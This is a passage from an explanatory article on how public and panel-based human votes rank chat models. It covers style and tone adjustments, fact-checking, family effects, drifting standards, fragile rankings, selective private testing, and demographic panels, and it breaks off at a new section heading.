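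Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its replies are typically one rescaled unit longer. A's log-odds of winning are 0.405, and length accounts for 0.249 of that. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, so most of A's lead comes from length.

The adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first.

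The separate coefficients are less reliable than the overall adjustment. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer replies tend to contain more lists. Style control can also remove part of a real advantage when longer replies are better. LMSYS gives the example of a reply that explains its reasoning, which makes it longer and may also make it better.

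The effect of formatting may also depend on conversation length. In the French study, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single user message, but only 7.4% higher odds in multi-turn conversations. For headings, the figures were 11.1% and 6.8%. People who write several messages may want different things from those who write one, so this doesn't prove that users stop caring about bold text as they go on. But using a single formatting coefficient for all votes could overcorrect the multi-turn ones.

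### Controlling for tone

In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rated the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation on five levels from "very negative" to "very positive", and Arena added these ratings to the calculation as extra terms. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose.

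Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes the latter result to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and prefer the reply that does it properly.

Tone can also be a result of quality. A model that solves the parent's problem has good news to report, while one that can't will probably sound apologetic. Voters may then prefer the cheerful reply mostly because it solves the problem. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that positive replies might simply be better.

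### Is style part of quality?

The main objection to adjusting scores for style is that style is often part of what makes a reply good. A quiz plan is easier to follow as a numbered list than as unbroken text, but bold headings make a ghost story worse. Style control gives each formatting feature the same coefficient in both cases, so it can't separate useful formatting from decoration.

Arena accepted much of this objection in July 2026, writing that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." The choice of score should therefore depend on how the model's replies will be used. Someone who will read them as written has reason to care about the unadjusted score, while a company that will put the text into its own layout should care more about the adjusted one.

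However, even the first person may care less about length than Arena voters appear to. Arena shows voters two replies side by side, and Smith and colleagues found a much stronger preference for longer replies in that format.

The importance of style also varies with the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking as the default for search.

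### Confident wording and missed errors

A more serious worry is that good style can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave models hidden instructions to write either with authority or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and used similar instructions to vary the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

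Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive texts. The same was true of inconsistency, meaning text that misstated information from the request. Crowdworkers thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

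Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but better texts might also seem more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raises ratings. The error checks are stronger evidence of bias, because the researchers deliberately varied the wording and compared the ratings with their own error counts. However, they acknowledge that their checks weren't fully independent. The models were from 2023, and newer models may make errors that are harder to spot.

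A separate part of the study helps explain why votes can miss errors. Crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and others rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect. Raters can easily see a refusal but have to check facts to find errors in them.

The paid workers were judging other people's requests, whereas Arena voters judge replies to their own. A voter may know more about the subject than a paid worker, or may be asking because they don't know it. None of the style adjustments would remove the bias toward assertive replies. Controlling for tone wouldn't, because a cheerful reply isn't necessarily assertive. Adding a term for assertiveness would adjust only for its average effect on votes, and wouldn't show which replies were wrong.

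In July 2026, Arena responded by checking facts directly. Automated search agents estimate how likely each checkable claim in a reply is to be true. The reply whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins the factual comparison. A reply with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. An optional ranking weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%.

Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from text conversations and judged 87% of them true. Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with human preference. As the ranking gave more weight to factual accuracy, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. The checkers can make mistakes, and the ranking is most useful for replies that make claims about the world, because a ghost story, for example, contains few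 facts to check.

### Near-copies and the one-score assumption

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether one score per model is enough. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related, without looking at the votes. Then they estimated a multiplier, k, for each kind of pair:

ln(odds) = k(s_A − s_B)

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, k is always 1. A higher value means that votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. The table shows the estimates from the 1.8 million votes, after the researchers dropped ties and pairs with few votes. They set k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated the other values relative to that.

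| Kind of pair | Example | k | A predicted 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | Two dated releases of GPT-4 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters | 1.26 | 74% |
| Other models from one lab | Different generations | 1.12 | 72% |
| Unrelated models | Different labs | 1 | 70% |

For example, the larger Llama 3 won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one. Their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

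Thurstone's law of comparative judgment offers an explanation for why votes can separate two similar models more clearly than two unrelated ones, because variation that two replies share cancels out. Suppose two versions of one model both suggest a quiz night in the same cheerful tone, but the older version's reply doesn't account for the hall's capacity. A parent who dislikes quizzes will mark both down equally, so that mistake is likely to decide the vote. If an unrelated model suggests a sponsored walk, the parent may choose it just because walks are more fun. Taste then adds variation unrelated to which model is better and pulls the result closer to 50%.

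Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of comparisons) than between unrelated models (35%). The two findings are compatible because two versions often write nearly the same answer, which leads to a tie, but when their answers differ, the voter has little else to weigh.

The text of the replies partly supports this explanation. Votes were more one-sided when two models tended to use similar wording, while similarity of meaning mattered less. Similar wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect in 135,634 votes from 2025, but not in the 2024 data. Related models may also be good at the same kinds of request, or appeal to the same voters. Bakshi and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations.

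The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 1.37 multiplier comes from only 17 pairs of versions and has a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.76. The newer votes gave 1.24. The multiplier for versions fell to 1.19 when the researchers counted ties as half wins, as Arena does. At 1.19, a predicted 70% would become about 73%.

Correcting the scores hardly changed the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and none moved by more than eight. An eight-point change shifts a model's expected win rate in a head-to-head comparison by about one percentage point. No two closely related models swapped places. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the overall order.

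The correction matters more to a company deciding whether a new version of its model is better than the old one. The leaderboard scores will probably rank the better version higher but understate how often users would choose it. Votes that compare the two versions directly avoid this problem, and Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 of them would usually give the win rate to within about three percentage points.

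### Which turn decided the vote

A vote cast after several turns doesn't show which part of the conversation decided it. Suppose the parent sends three messages before voting for model B. B's first idea may have been so good that the parent forgave two weaker replies. Or A may have been ahead until its last reply suggested selling 150 tickets for a hall that holds 120. Or perhaps B was slightly better throughout. All three conversations produce the same vote, which a Bradley–Terry model treats like one cast after a single reply.

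Because the models have parallel histories, the vote may also reflect which model's idea the parent followed up. Style control doesn't correct for this because it adjusts only for the length and formatting of the text.

Votes later in a session also complicate scoring because the new models continue from earlier models' replies. After a win, LMArena gave the next two models a shared history that included the winning reply. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model inherited the replies on its own side of the screen.

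These inherited replies seem to affect the results. All of Google's Gemini models scored lower when LMArena included later votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. Two Gemini 2.5 models did better in later votes when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. A later vote may therefore partly measure how well a model continues from another model's replies.

Since March 2026, Arena has collected more votes in the middle of conversations by turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Users can skip the vote, and Arena counts only votes for one model or the other. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation, as it had done for style, and began counting the votes. The terms correct for average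 advantages but don't show what decided any particular vote.

The simplest remedy would be to ask voters to mark the reply that mattered most, but the recency effect might skew their answers towards the last reply. A vote after every reply would rely less on memory, but it would interrupt the conversation and still wouldn't show how much each reply counted in the final choice. Arena could try either method on a small random share of conversations and check whether the extra questions change how people vote.

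## How stable public votes and rankings are

Arena combines votes from many people over many months. More votes make its scores more precise, but they don't correct for changes in voters' standards or for companies choosing which scores to publish.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting standards | Voters judge the same models more harshly as time passes | Keep some unchanged models in the voting and measure against them |
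| Sampling error | A few votes decide which of two close models ranks higher | Collect more votes, or report a tie |
| Selective submission | A company tests many versions and publishes only the best score | Score the released version on new votes, and publish every test |

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chat model has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested the second explanation with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in every vote were fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or downloadable open models. The researchers excluded names such as gemini-pro, which can refer to different models over time.

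The researchers compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times. On average, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the trend is clearer than its size. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs that Arena tested for about two months or less, so the long trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

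Models on Arena improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all Arena votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so its share was a poor measure of the improvement.

### Ruling out other causes

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have removed the rise if something other than the voters had caused it.

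| Possible cause | Test | Remaining rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Adjust for language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 points |
| Harder requests | Use only easy English requests with no follow-up | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to the website | Compare votes only within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 points |
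| New voters | Compare each voter's votes over time | 1.90 points |
| New voters | Compare the same voter's votes on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |

The evidence on requests is the least conclusive, because the records include labels for the requests but not their text. A parent who asked for fundraiser ideas in 2023 might have asked for a full plan with a budget in 2024, and the labels might not capture the difference. The researchers estimate that, under one common assumption, requests could account for the whole rise only if all their features together explained about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the measured ones do. This offers limited reassurance because the measured features explain only 2% of the variation.

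Some of the comparisons of "the same voter" mix different people, because the records identify voters only by a code derived from their network address. A family or a university may share one address, and one person may vote from several. The comparisons are still evidence against the idea that harsher newcomers simply replaced more generous early users, since many newcomers would have had new addresses.

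But newcomers did judge more harshly. An address's first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" on the same pair for each month later that the address first appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that people arrived with higher expectations after using better AI elsewhere. But later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people, and a regular voter with a new address would count as a newcomer.

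Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make people harsher in the next, which fits a gradual change in expectations better than a brief contrast effect. The votes can't show whether people demanded more or became better at spotting faults. They also can't show that better models caused the change, because average model quality rose almost perfectly in step with time. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

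### Comparisons held steady

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The data from that year cover seven and a half months. In that time "both are bad" gained roughly 14 points as a share of all votes, whereas any change in how often the stronger model won was probably no larger than 1.9 points in either direction (the 95% interval).

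The 2023 results are less consistent. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, but those months had few votes, which covered a small set of early models.

Researchers who want to compare results from different years should rely on votes about which of two answers is better, because these don't depend on a remembered standard. They should also record the date of every verdict on whether an answer is good enough. It would also help to ask both questions about every pair. With Arena's buttons, a parent who finds two fundraiser plans poor but one slightly better than the other can report only one of those opinions.

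Drifting standards can still affect a ranking, depending on how "both are bad" votes are counted. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of decisive votes while the decisive share of all votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as large a fall as in 2024. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, as in Chen and colleagues' own ratings, the stronger model's score drops from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks.

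### Correcting for drift with frozen models

A frozen reference model never changes and stays in the voting, so if its results get worse, something else must have changed. The figures below are invented to show the correction.

| "Both are bad" votes | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of frozen reference models | 15% | 23% | +8 points |
| Pairs that include model X | 12% | 22% | +10 points |
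| Model X after correction | | | +2 points |

After comparison with the reference models, only two points of model X's ten-point drop need an explanation specific to X. Without that comparison, X would seem to have become much worse.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average to 0.19 points, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

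The correction removes any change that affects all the models equally, whether it comes from voters, requests or the website. It is therefore useful even when the cause is unknown, but its success is no extra evidence that voters caused the drift. Showing people the same saved answers each year would be a stricter check, because the requests would stay the same too.

The uncorrected figure is sometimes the relevant one. If people now need more from a chat model, an old model does serve them less well than it did before. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both figures.

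### How few votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated the ranking.

| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
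|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a preview version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models. Removing those votes was enough to put it ahead of another GPT-4 preview. In one case, a student had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to review the answers, and it rated GPT-4's list clearly better because the other list wasn't specific to C++. But the student may have preferred the other list's chatbot and image recognition projects.

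The researchers deliberately removed the most influential votes, which makes the result less alarming. When they instead removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other datasets, the top model stayed first in every trial.

A lead that depends on two votes is best treated as a tie. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by confidence intervals, as Arena does, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place. Collecting more votes would help, but close models can take a great many to separate. A five-point lead means winning about 50.7% of decisive votes. Detecting that lead from direct comparisons would take about 38,000 judgements, by the same formula that gives 780 for a win rate of 55%.

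MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn. Its judges were mostly graduate students, and its 80 multi-turn questions were written to expose differences between models. Huang and colleagues think both features probably helped. However, MT-bench included only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely. The ranking was also fairly stable with an AI judge, so human expertise can't fully explain the stability.

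First place is easier to change when the leading models are close. After the researchers took out every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing first place required removing 38 votes instead of two. The problem also occurs outside chat models. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games was enough to change the top team in a ranking.

### Private tests before release

Sampling error becomes a bigger problem when a company can test several versions of a model and choose which score to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of allowing a few favoured companies to do this. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4, they found 27 unreleased Meta models under code names, ten from Google and none from academic labs. They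 identified the models by asking each one who had made it, so some of the counts may be wrong.

The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If a company submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

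LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, but picking the higher of two scores that differ only by chance still overstates the model's quality. The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate a gain of 50 to 100 points. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

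New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that Arena voters like best. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because it helps companies find their best models. The advantage becomes misleading when the public gets a different version. In April 2025, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to add the downloadable version to the site.

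### Uneven exposure

Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena showed some companies' models more often than others'. Individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on their busiest days, while the peak for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows new models more often to score them sooner, and popular ones more often because visitors want to try them.

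Extra votes make a model's score more precise but don't automatically raise it, because Bradley–Terry scores account for the strength of opponents. A more serious concern is that companies receive the requests sent to their models and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On a set of Arena requests, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, while the version with 70% Arena data in its training examples won 49.9%. Adding Arena data didn't improve the model's score on a general knowledge test.

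LMArena replied that this test used 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, not Arena's voters. The test is therefore good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style requests, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise in the public ranking.

Part of the dispute was over which models count as open. LMArena criticised a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the data and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama, which people can download but whose makers don't release everything needed to reproduce them. Singh and colleagues report 29.7% for these models and 8.9% for fully open ones, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

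They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old requests, while the mix of requests continues to change. For example, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model especially good at Russian could have been retired before this increase helped its score. Retiring old models also removes the frozen references needed to measure drift.

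### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. But it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

The table compares the main proposals with the current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

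| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private tests | Arena gives these scores only to the company |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | Companies may test several, with no published limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule, but Arena publishes a list of retired models |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |

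Arena's main remedy is to collect new votes after release. In May 2025, LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. In September, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that a company had tested anonymously before release. It also began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

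Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

These rules deal with lucky scores and switched models, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried before choosing one. Publishing that number beside each score would help, even if the rejected versions' scores stayed private.

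Outside checks also depend on access to the votes. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used records that Arena's operators had released. In the May 2025 policy, the operators promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard from that July, but in the current policy they promise only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform".

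## Recruited panels with controlled sampling

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its rankings reflect whoever chooses to vote. With a recruited panel, researchers decide in advance how many people of each age, ethnic group or political party take part. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chat models. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Prolific also sells human evaluations and preference data to AI developers and advertises HUMAINE alongside them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that carefully chosen panels matter.

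### From recruitment to ranking

The panel covered 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. People could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part up to three times. Participants earned £9 an hour, and a session took about 15 minutes.

Each group had its own tournament. The software kept an estimate of every chat model's strength and its uncertainty, and chose the pairs whose result was hardest to predict. This saves votes, because a match between an excellent model and a terrible one reveals little. But it makes raw win rates misleading, since strong models mostly face other strong ones.

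Participants chose a topic "relevant to your work, studies, hobbies, or daily life", according to the instructions quoted in *HUMAINE* (2025), the team's announcement of the project. The two models kept parallel histories. Each conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. HUMAINE apparently counts a question and its answer as one turn.

GPT-4o-mini read the messages as they arrived and warned people who typed single words, pasted the same text repeatedly or jumped between unrelated topics. Participants were removed after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of them. Far more people failed the check that Ji and colleagues used, but that was a check for careless ratings. This one covered only the messages, so someone who chatted properly and then clicked at random would have passed.

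Participants then chose model A, model B or a tie on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety, and the fifth was about which model was better overall. The four specific questions came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated chats on 30 qualities. The researchers merged qualities whose ratings were correlated. The main study collected 119,890 answers from nearly 24,000 comparisons, about one comparison per person.

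To turn the answers into a ranking, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model, treating ties as a separate outcome. They also let a chat model's score depend on who was judging it:

score = θ + (u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics) / √3

Here θ is the chat model's general strength, and each u is a bonus or penalty to that strength among people in one group. Dividing the three adjustments by √3 keeps their combined effect on the same scale as a single adjustment.

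The analysis is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much groups, such as age groups, differ in general. If age groups mostly agree, an odd result in one of them is probably noise, and the analysis shrinks that group's adjustment towards zero. The more the groups differ, the less it shrinks the adjustment. But the formula adds the adjustments together, so it can't represent a taste found only among, say, older Conservatives.

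### Reweighting to the population

Groups of similar size are convenient for comparing groups, but they don't match the population. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to groups that are too small in the sample. Suppose a study recruits equal numbers of younger and older adults in a country where 70% of adults are older:

| Group | People in the study | Share of the population | Votes for model A |
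|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 500 | 30% | 300 (60%) |
| Older | 500 | 70% | 200 (40%) |

The raw votes are split evenly, 500 to 500. The reweighted result is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

so model B is ahead. In effect, each younger person's vote counts as 0.6 of a vote and each older person's as 1.4. Unequal weights also cost some precision. These 1,000 votes are about as informative as 1,000² / (500 × 0.6² + 500 × 1.4²), or roughly 860, equally weighted ones.

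HUMAINE applies the same kind of average to the adjustments in its formula. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must have come from another source.

Reweighting corrects only for the characteristics in the table. Older people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and counting each of them 1.4 times gives that difference more influence.

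A model's final score is its expected number of points from being compared once with every other model, with half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

### Differences between groups

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

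Age might have mattered most because participants chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a model that was good at health questions would seem to appeal to older people. Petrova and colleagues released data on the conversations' characteristics with the votes, so researchers could check whether the age gap remains within a single topic. Sample size is unlikely to explain the result, because every group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

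Differences in rank can also seem larger than they are. When models have similar win rates, a change of one or two percentage points can move a model several places.

### Why most people called trust a tie

On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, while only 10% were ties on the overall winner. According to HUMAINE's announcement, the models may have been about equally trustworthy, or the question may often not have applied. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information, and sport and cooking were among the most common subjects. A model has few chances to behave unethically in a chat about football. Even on a serious topic, a participant who doesn't check the facts may trust a wrong answer as much as a right one.

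The question is also vague because it combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety. Someone who finds one model more honest and the other more careful might reasonably choose a tie.

Researchers could separate these explanations by deliberately adding a fault to one model's responses, such as dangerous medical advice. If participants still called a tie, it couldn't be because the models were equal. A "not applicable" button would show how often participants found nothing to judge in the conversation.

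Even the votes that named a winner on trust may have reflected more than trust. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the five answers. Prolific calls this a halo effect, like the one in the ratings of film conversations.

In December 2025, VentureBeat reported that Google's "trust score" had risen from 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% with Gemini 3 Pro. These percentages show how often each model ranked first on the trust question across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. A model could rank first in every group even if most participants chose a tie.

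### What PRISM adds

HUMAINE recorded only a few facts about each participant. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had already linked ratings of live chats to much fuller profiles in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, also through Prolific. Before chatting, participants described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity.

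Most participants then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. From then on, they rated pairs of replies from that model, so only the opening ratings compare different models.

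Researchers can use PRISM to check whether people choose what they say they want. The importance participants gave a quality beforehand was only weakly related to how much they later said it influenced their choice of model. PRISM also let participants mark a quality as not applicable, an option missing from HUMAINE's trust question.

The 21 models are now old, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the panel. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants from Africa, and a small Llama model placed seven positions lower among those from Asia. Part of this could again reflect differences in topic, but preferences also differed among people whose opening messages matched, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

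Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. Compared with representative panels of 100, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the full US sample better but suited non-white participants less well.

No model was most people's first choice. Even the most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of being rated best when shown with three others, compared with 25% if people chose at random.

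PRISM's sample was limited to English speakers who did paid online work, and it included only a few countries from most world regions. Models were also told to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, which reduced the influence of length but made the chats less like ordinary use.

### From groups to individuals

Two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics can want different answers. Prolific's later analysis found that demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged. The clearest basis it gives for that figure is how much participants wrote in optional comments, but demographics were also only very weakly linked to voting patterns. The finding is more credible because it doesn't help Prolific sell demographic panels.

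Demographic groups can rank models very differently even when demographics barely predict individual votes. Suppose model A beats model B 52% of the time among younger people and 48% among older people. Knowing someone's age barely helps predict their vote, yet the two groups rank the models in opposite orders.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* uses English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely individual tastes vary, then simulates 1,000 users with those tastes. The average simulated user slightly preferred answers with a table, but 42% of the users preferred answers without one, and 46% disliked emoji.

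Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of ten models for the average user. The table shows how often the simulated users would prefer an answer chosen another way to Gemini's.

| What is known | How the answer is chosen | Win rate against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The best of ten models' finished answers for the average user | 54% |
| The user's tastes | One model per user, for every request | 55% |
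| Both | The best of ten models' finished answers for that user | 65% |

The middle row is the closest estimate of what is lost by using a single average ranking. For 53% of the users, the best model was not Gemini. If the other 47% are counted as 50–50, the 53% would prefer their own best model's answer over Gemini's about 59% of the time. An average ranking therefore gives about half of users the wrong first choice, but their loss is moderate.

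The 65% is partly due to having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini, the one that best suited the user still won 61% of the time.

These are predictions from a statistical model, and no real user compared the chosen answers. The researchers also treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they couldn't separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. Someone who wants a table today may not want one tomorrow. If much of the variation is temporary, an average ranking loses less than the study suggests.

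Repeated votes by real people should help, but only if there are enough of them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) made a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

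That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The users averaged 59 requests each, spread over about 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. Also, the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 comes from analysing the same votes in two ways, so it can't reflect a difference in taste. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the overall ranking.

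### The cost of control

Recruiting a panel is expensive. Another team repeating HUMAINE's comparisons, of which there were about 24,000, would pay participants about £54,000 at £9 an hour and 15 minutes a session, plus Prolific's fee. The team would also have to guard against participants who let an AI agent do the work. Prolific promises clients double the cost of any submission that its checks flag as non-human (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*), but the guarantee doesn't cover agents that the checks miss.

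Paying people to take part doesn't easily give them a real need for the model's help. A paid participant might ask for school fundraiser ideas just to fill fifteen minutes. If they have no event to plan, they have no reason to tell the model that the hall holds 120 people, or to notice that its plan involves selling 150 tickets. A parent with an event next month has a reason to check the ticket count against the hall's capacity.

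HUMAINE's instructions encouraged people to discuss something relevant to their lives, and some probably did. But GPT-4.1 judged that 92.6% of the conversations achieved their purpose, which suggests that many requests were easy for the models. When both models succeed, participants may have little to compare except style.

Arena's visitors are unpaid and bring their own requests, although some may only be testing the models. A panel is better for finding out whether older people prefer a different model, but it may not be better for showing which model is more useful. Researchers could improve on both by recruiting people who already have a task to finish, such as parents planning a school event, while controlling for age and background.

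## Ratings collected over weeks of use and inside products

People who use a chat model at home or at work already have their own tasks, and many products let them rate a reply with a click. Companies get this feedback almost free, without recruiting anyone, but they can't control which users rate replies or which replies those users choose to rate.

### Who clicks, and about what

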